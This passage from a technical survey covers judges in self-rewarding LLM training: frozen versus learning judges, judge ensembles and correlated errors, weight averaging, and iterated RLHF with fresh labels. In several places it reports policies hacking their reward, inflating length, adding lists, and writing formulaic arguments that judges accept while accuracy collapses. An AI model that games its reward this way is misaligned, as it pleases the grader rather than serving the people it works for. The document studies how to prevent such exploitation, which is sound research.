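*J-Zero* attributes the split after round 3 to the solver reaching the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. The learning judge's labels on subtask pairs may also have improved around then, which could also explain the timing. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the loop, compared the answers in the learning judge's training pairs. Its agreement with the labels on subtask pairs was only 21.1% in the first round, stayed below 50% until round 4, and later reached 70–80%. Its agreement on solver–challenger pairs, however, fell from 87.9% to about 66%.

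In the first round, only about 55% of the judge's training labels were right, hardly better than guessing. A judge trained on such labels had little chance of beating a frozen one. The two runs may have diverged when they did because the learning judge's training labels had become useful by then. The ceiling is still the natural explanation for the frozen run levelling off, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

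The results with a smaller judge suggest that a judge's size is not the main limit on the solver's performance. With a frozen 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the solver scored 52.06 on the checkable benchmarks and 19.58 on the open-ended ones. The open-ended score is 3.2 points higher than with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge. Training the smaller judge raised the two scores by 0.56 and 2.75 points, less than training the larger one did. If size were the main limit, the smaller judge should have held the solver back more and benefited more from training.

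The learning judge showed no sign of drift. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten rounds. But those answers are fixed, so this is weak evidence about the judge's accuracy on the solver's new answers. The benefit also varied with the solver. The full system raised the overall average of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already had instruction training, only from 30.6 to 31.7.

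### Anchoring a judge that learns

DynamicRubric, the method in the Tsinghua and Tencent paper, also trains the judge on the current policy's answers, but adds a fixed data set to keep the judge from learning useless distinctions. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. A rubric generator reads all eight and writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen verifier applies the criteria, and an answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The generator and the policy start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B, and training alternates between them.

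The generator's reward has two parts. The first directly counters loss of signal by encouraging criteria that separate the eight answers. If a share $\bar v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion scores $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, and this part of the reward is the weighted average of the scores over all criteria. A criterion that four of the eight answers meet scores 0.25, one that seven meet scores 0.11, and one that all eight meet scores 0.

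By itself, this reward does not measure quality. A criterion such as "uses a numbered list" could earn the maximum, and reversing every verdict would leave the reward unchanged. The second part, which the paper calls the anchor objective, sets which answers should count as better, using Nectar, a public data set with seven answers to each prompt, ranked from best to worst.

The generator writes its criteria after seeing only the current policy's answers. The verifier then applies those criteria to the ranked answers, which gives them scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$, with $S_1$ for the best. The reward is

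$$R_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_{i<j}\frac{\log\sigma(S_i-S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}.$$

Each numerator is the log of the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-ranked answer wins. The denominator gives more weight to answers near the top and to close neighbours in the ranking. The comparison of first with second has a weight of 1, first with third 1/2, and sixth with seventh 1/32.

The numbered-list criterion now helps only if the higher-ranked answers in Nectar also tend to use numbered lists. The generator can't tailor its criteria to the ranked answers because it isn't given them. It will still learn any bias in the rankings, such as a preference for long answers.

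The researchers tested each part by training the generator without it. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of answers with known preferences.

| Training of the rubric generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Anchor objective only | 52.7% |
| Separation reward only | 56.9% |
| Both | 58.1% |

The anchor adds a surprisingly small 1.2 points. This may be partly because of the scoring, which seems to count ties as errors, since the untrained generator got only 36.4% on a test with two answers per question, where guessing would get 50%. If so, any criteria that separate the answers would raise accuracy considerably. The ablation also used answers from a single version of the policy, so it doesn't test the anchor over many rounds, where it should matter most because small errors in direction have time to accumulate.

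A separate experiment tested whether the generator needs up-to-date answers. After updating the generator and the policy once each, the researchers continued training the generator. Training on answers from the current policy improved it further, while training on answers from the original policy could make it worse. In the next policy update, the newly trained generator also led to larger improvements than the old one on all four writing and conversation benchmarks.

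This supports keeping a judge up to date, but the stale version trained twice on answers from the same policy, so repetition may explain some of its decline. The experiment also covers only two rounds, too few to show whether the generator would drift later.

Training with the rubric generator raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.5% to 67.1%, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as grader, whereas training with a fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 35.2%. The reward model had matched known preferences more often than the rubric generator on most of the tests, including 85.2% against 69.8% on RM-Bench, so a judge's starting accuracy did not predict how well it would train the policy.

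These comparisons don't isolate the effect of learning, because the rubric generator also receives all eight answers before writing its criteria. The win rate was 58.5% with fixed criteria that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompt alone. WeChat Search now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric, but Tencent has kept the figures from its test on users confidential.

Problems with checkable solutions can also anchor a judge, as they do for Kimi K2. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that this judge ranks answers through pairwise comparisons, and that Moonshot AI's report lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. Updates based on checkable problems correct only the errors that show up on those problems. A judge trained on software test results might become more careful about details in general, but the tests cannot correct a preference for long essays.

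Qwen-AgentWorld (June 2026), another large-scale system, uses a rule-based verifier to supply part of the reward. How much this protects against drift depends on the size of that part. Suppose the verifier supplies 30% of the reward and a judge supplies the other 70%. A correct answer that the judge scores 0.5 earns $0.3+0.7\times0.5=0.65$, while a wrong answer that the judge scores 1.0 earns 0.7, so the policy still learns to write the wrong one. The correct answer earns more only if the judge scores the wrong answer less than $0.3/0.7\approx0.43$ above it.

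### Why the results differ

SCOPE and J-Zero reached different results with a frozen judge. The best explanation is that SCOPE's judge could check answers against facts from a document, while J-Zero's judge had only its general sense of a good answer. The systems are otherwise similar in that both have a challenger that keeps writing harder tasks, and their policies are of similar size. Two of SCOPE's experiments support this explanation. Scores fell when the criteria left out facts from the document, and they collapsed when the tasks no longer related to it.

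Training length can't explain the difference. J-Zero's frozen run levelled off after three rounds (45 training steps for the solver), while SCOPE was still improving after six (120 steps). Short runs can miss problems, though, since SCOPE's failures and the split in J-Zero appeared only around the third round.

The type of task matters mainly because it determines what a judge can check. In J-Zero, learning helped the judge more on open-ended work than on checkable work. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, a frozen judge nearly matched the answer key in mathematics, where a capable model can follow each step. SCOPE's tasks were also open-ended, but the documents gave a frozen judge something to check.

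The contrast between Wang's small judges and the 27-billion-parameter one suggests that a judge's starting strength affects how easily a policy can fool it. The evidence that it also limits how good the policy can become is weak. A smaller frozen judge did better on J-Zero's open-ended benchmarks, and larger graders barely helped SCOPE.

Each of these systems gives the judge something to learn from besides its own verdicts. J-Zero gets its labels from the way the system produced the answers, DynamicRubric uses outside rankings, and Kimi K2 uses checkable problems. Human labels could serve the same purpose. These systems' success therefore does not support the original self-rewarding loop or meta-judging, in which the labels come from the model's own verdicts.

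A frozen judge seems safer when it has reliable material to check answers against, as long as the tasks keep getting harder and something outside the judge limits answer length. When the judge can rely only on general preferences, updating it with labels from another source seems worthwhile. These conclusions come from comparing systems that also differ in many other ways. A firmer test would be to train the same policy with a frozen judge and with a learning judge, each with and without that material, for at least ten rounds.

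## Scoring with several judges

A policy that trains against one judge can learn to exploit that judge's errors, whether the judge is frozen or keeps training. A judge ensemble combines several judges' scores into one reward, in the hope that when one judge overrates an answer, the others won't. It is mainly a defence against overoptimisation, and it works less well the more often the judges make the same mistakes.

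### Rules for combining scores

Suppose $k$ judges give an answer the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning these into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

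The minimum takes the lowest score, so an answer scores well only if every judge rates it highly. The penalised mean subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so an answer loses reward when the judges' scores differ. When judges only pass or fail an answer, or only pick the better of two, a majority vote replaces the mean. A fifth method averages the judges' weights, merging them into one model before scoring.

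The rules can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose judge A adds 0.3 points for every 100 words, judge B adds 0.2 and judge C adds nothing.

| | 400 words, true quality 3.8 | 200 words, true quality 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Judge B | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Judge C | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 4.47 | 4.33 |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote |
| Minimum | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Penalised mean, $\lambda=1$ | 4.22 | 4.27 |

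The mean and the majority vote rank the two answers incorrectly because two of the three judges are biased. The minimum ranks them correctly because judge C has no length bonus. The penalised mean ranks them correctly at $\lambda=1$ but not at $\lambda=0.5$, where the longer answer scores 4.34 and the shorter one 4.30. If judge C had the same bonus as judge B, every rule would rank the longer answer first.

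Taking the minimum score also requires judges that score on the same scale. If one judge marks everything two points lower than the others, it sets the minimum almost every time, and the ensemble amounts to one judge. Reward models trained on preference pairs are prone to this because their training fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

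### How much error averaging removes

Let each judge's error have variance $s^2$, and let any two judges' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances and divides by $k^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{k\,s^2+k(k-1)\,r\,s^2}{k^2}=s^2\left(\frac1k+\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)r\right).$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, the error variance of the average score is $s^2(0.2+0.8\times0.6)=0.68\,s^2$. Averaging therefore removes about a third of the error variance, but would remove four fifths if the judges were independent. The table gives the share of the variance that remains.

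| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The last column follows from splitting each judge's error into a part $B$ that all the judges share and a part $e_i$ of its own. Judge $i$ then gives the score $Q+B+e_i$, where $Q$ is the true quality, and the mean score is

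$$Q+B+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i.$$

Adding judges shrinks only the final term. The variance of the shared part $B$ stays at $rs^2$. In the example with five judges, that is $0.6/0.68=88\%$ of the remaining error variance.

Averaging therefore removes much of the less harmful error and leaves the shared error, which the policy can learn to exploit.

### Tests on separate reward models

The first controlled tests used ordinary reward models, which read an answer and output a number. Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" model stands in for human raters. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models in most tests had 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The researchers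 trained the reward models on the gold model's labels for 46,000 prompts, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels. The gold score never started to fall as $n$ increased under the minimum or the penalised mean, and it did so under the plain mean only with noisy labels.

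Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 training steps, scoring by the minimum or the penalised mean reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without visibly lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the score considerably.

In the noisy setting, when the policy trained on the mean of the five judges' scores, it exploited the mean by moving towards answers that only some judges overrated. This increased the variance between the judges' scores about 2.5-fold, compared with an increase of about 20% with the disagreement penalty. Four judges did nearly as well as five, and clearly better than three.

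Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether the judges' shared origin limited this protection. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. This let them compare *fine-tuning ensembles*, whose members start from the same pretrained model, with *pretraining ensembles*, whose members start from different ones. They tested both kinds on summarising Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and writing summaries faithful to a source.

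On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. But two models with different pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the dialogue task. On Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ selection with the largest models gave these win rates against the original policy, as judged by a larger reward model:

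| Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

Using judges with different pretraining more than doubled the gain, and it also helped in reinforcement learning. Many policies trained on single judges or fine-tuning ensembles scored lower on the larger reward model as training went on, but those trained on pretraining ensembles rarely did. Scores from a prompted language model that had not seen the preference data showed more of this decline. The rule for combining the judges' scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

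Even the pretraining ensembles failed to prevent some habits. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training with the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists, as they were with three of the five single judges. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the factual summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble is a good measure of uncertainty for answers similar to the training data, but not for answers far from it, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

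They tracked these habits only for the mean score, so a stricter rule, such as the minimum, might have limited the lists, which two of the five judges encouraged less than the others did. But the minimum did worse overall.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the only errors in the labels were the random reversals, which ensembles are good at removing. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their tasks and measured habits in the text directly.

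### Averaging weights

Running five judges takes about five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings and data orders, and then averaging their weights into one model. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any of its members. The method works only if the members share their pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough that averaging good models produces another good model.

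On Reddit summaries, a policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. Averaging more models delayed the collapse of an independent control score but didn't prevent it, and going from six models to ten didn't raise the score's peak. The language model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the reward models' training data, so the comparisons can't reveal biases that came from those labels.

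Ramé and colleagues also compared weight averaging with averaging the scores of two models. The two were about equally accurate on new data, but weight averaging was better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. They explain this with a simplified model in which a share $p$ of the training runs learn to rely on some feature of the text. Averaging scores gives that feature an influence proportional to $p$, while averaging weights gives it an influence proportional to $p^2$. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore outweighs one that 30% learn by 9 to 1 under weight averaging, compared with 3 to 1 under score averaging. Weight averaging thus suppresses quirks of single runs, but a bias that every run learns has $p=1$ and keeps its full influence under both methods.

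### How often language-model judges err together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether prompted language models from different companies are more independent than reward models with a common ancestor. It used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

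The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. To express this as a number of votes, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r},$$

which is the reciprocal of the bracket in the variance formula above. For nine judges it gives 2.18 independent votes. The first five judges already supplied 1.96, and no number of judges with this correlation could supply more than $1/0.391\approx2.6$.

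The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members erred independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. On two other data sets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel. A test on preference pairs, which is closer to a training judge's task, also gave about two effective votes.

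The objection that a panel can't beat its best judge is weaker in training than in evaluation, because nobody knows in advance which judge is best. The gains in Eisenstein and colleagues' study were over the average single judge, not the best one. Ramé and colleagues found that their most accurate reward model on test data was not always the best at selecting answers. Using a panel reduces the risk of choosing the wrong judge.

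*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports weaker dependence among ten open-weight judges, which together were worth 3.51 independent votes. Two Qwen judges trained identically except for the random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, five judges with a correlation of 0.375 are worth 2.0 votes, and five with a correlation of 0.24 are worth 2.6. Judges from different model families still shared errors, though on one data set judges from the same family erred together noticeably more often.

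### Panels as a training reward

These correlations were measured on fixed items, but training pushes the policy towards answers on which the judges make the same mistake. A panel is therefore likely to give the most protection at the start of training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a direct test on GSM8K. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, judged its own answers alongside three frozen models from other families: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo (12B). Each judge read the solution and gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities.

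Averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities gives low ones more influence than a plain average does. If three judges give 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms is equivalent to 0.29. The reward therefore lay between the mean and the minimum.

The reward rose more smoothly than with the policy as its only judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy again found formulaic arguments that most of the judges accepted. With a single judge, these had included repeating the final answer and declaring it the only logical conclusion. Three of the four judges were frozen, so judge drift can't explain much of the collapse, which came from overoptimisation against weaknesses the judges shared.

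Zhou's panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges failed in the same way under a stricter rule, which required all three to approve an answer. Both experiments used fairly small judges on school mathematics, and neither let the judges reason at length before scoring. A panel of stronger judges might take longer to fail, but Kohli's results give little reason to expect strong models to make independent mistakes.

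### Panels made of copies of the policy

In a self-rewarding loop, the panel that needs the fewest resources is the policy itself, asked to grade each answer several times. Yuan and colleagues use such a panel, with three grades per answer. Averaging the grades can't correct a bias they all share, but it helps against loss of signal because fewer answers tie. For example, the average of five whole-number grades can take values 0.2 apart. Averaging doesn't break ties when every grade is already at the top of the scale.

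Separately fine-tuned copies would differ somewhat more, like the members of a fine-tuning ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest a real but small gain from using them. The gain may be even smaller in a self-rewarding loop, because the reward models in that study all learned from fixed external labels. Copies trained on the loop's own verdicts would learn the same errors each round. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

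The disagreement penalty transfers poorly for the same reason. It only penalises answers that the judges score differently, and copies will often agree on an answer that their shared bias favours. In the worked example, one judge without a length bonus corrected the minimum, which no number of extra judges with the bonus would have changed. Developers would therefore gain more from adding one judge with different pretraining than from adding several copies.

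Weight averaging suits copies of a model because they share their pretraining. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints from a single training run worked less well than averaging separate runs, because the checkpoints were too similar or the early ones too weak. This finding counts against averaging successive rounds of one model, even though the loop already produces those versions.

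Coste and colleagues left open whether their results hold when the reward models are retrained during the policy's training, a question that a later study of repeated RLHF addresses. None of the experiments described here covers several rounds of self-rewarding training with a panel of judges, so it is unknown for how many rounds a panel would protect against drift.

### What a panel costs per round

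The compute needed for scoring grows with the number of judges, their size and the length of their verdicts. Wu and colleagues' loop made about 385,000 judgments per round, eleven for each answer. Five judges that each graded every answer once would make about 175,000. If each judge were the same size as the policy, the panel would use less than half as much compute as the repeated self-judgments. Averaging the panel's scores would also even out some differences between models, as well as sampling noise.

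Larger judges need more computation. The four judges in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* have about 22 billion parameters in total, compared with 4 billion for the policy, so scoring an answer took roughly 5.5 times as much computation as it would have with the policy as the only judge. This was still practical because each judge only had to read the answer and assign a probability to a short verdict. The whole experiment ran on a single H200 processor. Judges that write out their reasoning for hundreds of tokens would need far more computation.

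Several judges need less compute if they share most of their network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers did about as well in reinforcement learning as three complete reward models, and needed one pass over the training data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which small trainable add-ons to a common model resisted exploitation better than separate output layers did. Weight averaging takes the least compute to run, but a loop that updates its judge would have to repeat all the fine-tuning runs every round. All three methods require judges that share a pretrained model, so the judges can't differ in pretraining, which was the kind of difference that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

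## Adding fresh human preference data in each round

Adding more judges doesn't correct errors that all of them share with the model. Human preference labels come from outside the training loop, and training the model doesn't change what people prefer. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings only once, to teach the model to judge before the first round. Developers of conventional RLHF systems were already collecting new human comparisons as training went on, as Anthropic did for an assistant in 2022 and Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023.

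In *iterated RLHF*, developers repeatedly collect human comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and then retrain the policy using the new reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers adopted this method because their reward model was unreliable on high-scoring answers, where they had too few comparisons.

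Little of the data from such projects is public. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Most experiments use a reward model in place of human labellers. *ActiveDPO* (2025) attributes this to the expense of paying people to label the new answers produced in every round.

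### Why labels on new answers help more

A reward model learns little about kinds of answer that rarely appear in its training comparisons. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers cite a made-up source. Of 1,000 pairs of its answers, about 20 would compare such an answer with one that has no made-up source. If a round of training raises the share to 30%, about 420 of 1,000 pairs from the updated policy would make that comparison. The new labels are therefore most informative about behaviors the policy has just picked up, which are also the ones a flawed judge may have encouraged.

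Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved a version of this for DPO. Let $C\ge1$ measure how poorly the starting policy's answers cover the differences that matter for the ideal policy, let $R$ be the greatest possible distance between the two policies' parameters, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is

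$$n_{\text{old}}\approx\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{new}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ is for labels on the starting policy's answers only and $n_{\text{new}}$ is for labels on each round's new answers. With $C=1000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900. Poor coverage multiplies the cost of precision when all the answers are old. When the answers are new, each round improves the coverage for the next, so the two costs no longer multiply.

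The proof assumes a simplified policy and labels that follow true preferences exactly. If the labeller is wrong, training converges to the labeller's preferences instead.

Kim and colleagues also ran experiments in which a fixed reward model supplied all the labels, so any advantage had to come from the new answers rather than a better labeller. Three rounds of DPO on new answers raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 31.97% to 45.44%, while three passes over a fixed set of pairs raised it to 41.26%. However, training on the fixed pairs gave better results on ARC (65.61 against 64.51) and TruthfulQA (57.16 against 55.54).

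Even accurate new labels can make a policy too confident if each round resets the reference model to the previous round's policy. In an ideal round, training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, where $r$ is its reward. With a fixed reference, later rounds aim for the same result. If the reference moves each time, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

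If two answers differ in reward by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7, and five rounds multiply them by 148. The policy eventually writes only the highest-scoring answer. In a test of a related method that updates the reference policy, the length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.81% in the third round and fell to 42.90% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already reflected in the policy was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.07%. The difference is small but in the direction the formula predicts.

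### Four rounds with simulated labellers

Wolf and colleagues tested how to run iterated RLHF when the reward model can be exploited. Their policy has 410 million parameters, and in most runs it trains against reward models with 70 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for the people. Each round has five steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
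2. The gold model labels one answer in each pair as better.
3. The researchers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds and train a new reward model, always from the same initial checkpoint.
4. They combine the new reward model with earlier ones to get a single reward.
5. They choose a starting policy and train it against that reward for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Steps 3 to 5 each involve a choice. The researchers ran four rounds of each combination they tested, nearly always with eight random seeds.

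| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only | Much better than a single round of RLHF |
| Preference data | A sample from all rounds, with the total size fixed | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| Preference data | Everything from all rounds | Best |
| Reward | Latest reward model, mean score or averaged weights | Similar to one another, and none matched training one model on all the data |
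| Starting policy | The original supervised model | Most reliable |
| Starting policy | A point between the last round's start and its finish | Improved each round but stayed behind |
| Starting policy | The latest policy | Average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three ways of choosing the data kept the score positive at high divergence, as long as the policy restarted from the supervised model. The number of labels alone can't explain the improvement, because a reward model trained only on the latest round had 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round. Those comparisons came from a policy that had already trained against a reward model.

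Keeping the old comparisons as well helped most at divergences between 50 and 200. It needs no extra labelling, but training the reward model takes longer with every round.

Combining reward models was less useful. The mean of all the rounds' scores did no better than the latest reward model, and averaging the weights did slightly better only at moderate divergences. With reward models of 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum both improved considerably and came close to training on all the data. Averaging the weights helped less than it did for Ramé and colleagues, perhaps because these reward models, unlike the members of the ensembles described earlier, had learned from different policies' answers.

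The starting policy determined whether early damage could be repaired. The interpolated start is

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k=(1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

where $\theta_{k-1}$ are the weights at the end of the previous round and $\eta$ sets how much of that round's training to keep. With $\eta=1$, training simply continues from the latest policy. In that case, the policy overoptimised again in round 2 and didn't recover, although the reward model had new labels on its answers. Its answers had become so uniform that further training could do little. Interpolation helped on average but didn't rescue the worst runs. Restarting from the supervised model removes the damage each time, at the cost of discarding whatever the policy had learned well.

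This is a concern for self-rewarding training, which normally continues from the latest policy. Fresh labels may be needed before the policy overoptimises, because a better judge can't necessarily undo the harm afterwards. But the comparison may overstate the danger, since 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty probably optimise a policy much harder than one round of DPO does.

The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed over the four rounds. Most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the settings. Because average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions. They rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance and computed the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

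$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are scores from the reward model, $b$ and $b'$ are scores from the gold model, and $k$ is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for very different ones. The measure is zero when the distributions match. In every round, it rose again once the policy had moved well beyond the answers with labels, and it rose fastest in the first round. Labels therefore go out of date within a round as well as between rounds.

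More rounds might not close the gap. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining settles on a stable reward model, but only if small changes in the reward model lead to small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning doesn't generally meet this condition.

Simulated labels also leave out much of what makes human labelling difficult. The gold model applies the same criteria in every round, while people get tired, disagree and change their minds. It also supplies both the training labels and the final score, so a policy that exploits the gold model's biases appears to improve. The experiment tests whether a small reward model can keep up with a larger one, but provides little evidence about whether either agrees with people.

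### Preference data inside a self-judging loop

The reward models in these experiments were separate from the policy. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, added outside preference data to a loop in which one model is both policy and judge. Training uses GRPO on three kinds of data:

- On mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, a program supplies the reward.
- On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers, reads them together, gives each a score and trains on those scores.
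- On sets of answers with a known ranking, the model scores the answers and earns a reward for matching the ranking.

The ranking reward is Kendall's tau, the statistic that CREAM uses to compare successive models. The rankings come from five public data sets and reflect a mixture of human and AI preferences. For the first 100 steps, the model trains without the open-ended prompts, so that it learns to judge responses before it has to judge its own. Lu and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which would have kept the policy close to a reference model.

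The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with different proportions of the three kinds of data. It also includes the untrained model and a policy trained against a separate frozen judge that had learned from the same preference data. GPT-4o graded the AlpacaEval answers, and the mathematics score is an average over six tests. A dash means the paper doesn't report a result.

| Preference : reasoning : open-ended | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | Judging accuracy on RewardBench |
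|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| Separate frozen judge | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | – | – | 62.39 |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 42.11 | 35.77 | – |

Equal proportions gave the best AlpacaEval score, and more preference data didn't raise it. The method also beat the separate judge on AlpacaEval when Lu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B (39.25 against 36.77) and from a Llama 3.1 model with extra reasoning training (41.49 against 36.15). They switched to that Llama model because reinforcement learning was unstable on the ordinary Llama 3.1 model and performance collapsed.

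Without preference data, judging accuracy reached only 62.39%, compared with 84.70% for a loop that had preference data but no reasoning problems. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards can't produce a reliable judge when training starts from a base model, which has had no instruction training. The result supports their conclusion but isn't evidence of judge drift, because the judge still improved slowly, ending 5 points more accurate than the untrained model. The paper also doesn't report how well the model trained without preference data answered prompts, so it's unclear how much a weak judge harms the policy.

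The paper's headline judging score of 85.15% comes from the training mixture without open-ended prompts, where the model never grades its own answers. The 84.70% score is better evidence that a judge can stay accurate while grading its own answers during training, although RewardBench uses fixed answers that the policy didn't write.

The benefit of labels may also depend on the starting model. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) reports that when Llama-3-70B-Instruct was trained as a judge over repeated rounds, labelled preferences from HelpSteer2 improved its RewardBench accuracy less per round than synthetic preferences did. A model that already judges fairly well may gain little from old, general-purpose labels.

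URPO's preference data are also old in this sense, because they contain other models' answers and stay the same throughout training. They anchor the judge but don't cover the new kinds of answers the policy starts to produce. Combining URPO with new labels on the current policy's answers would be a natural next experiment.

### How many labels, and on which answers

The largest of the recent studies of labelling efficiency comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and let a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro stand in for people. They compared four ways of spending up to 200,000 labels:

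- Label only the starting policy's answers, then train once.
- Collect 25,600 labels at a time on the latest policy's answers, and retrain from the start after each batch.
- Update the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.
- Do the same, but choose which answers to label.

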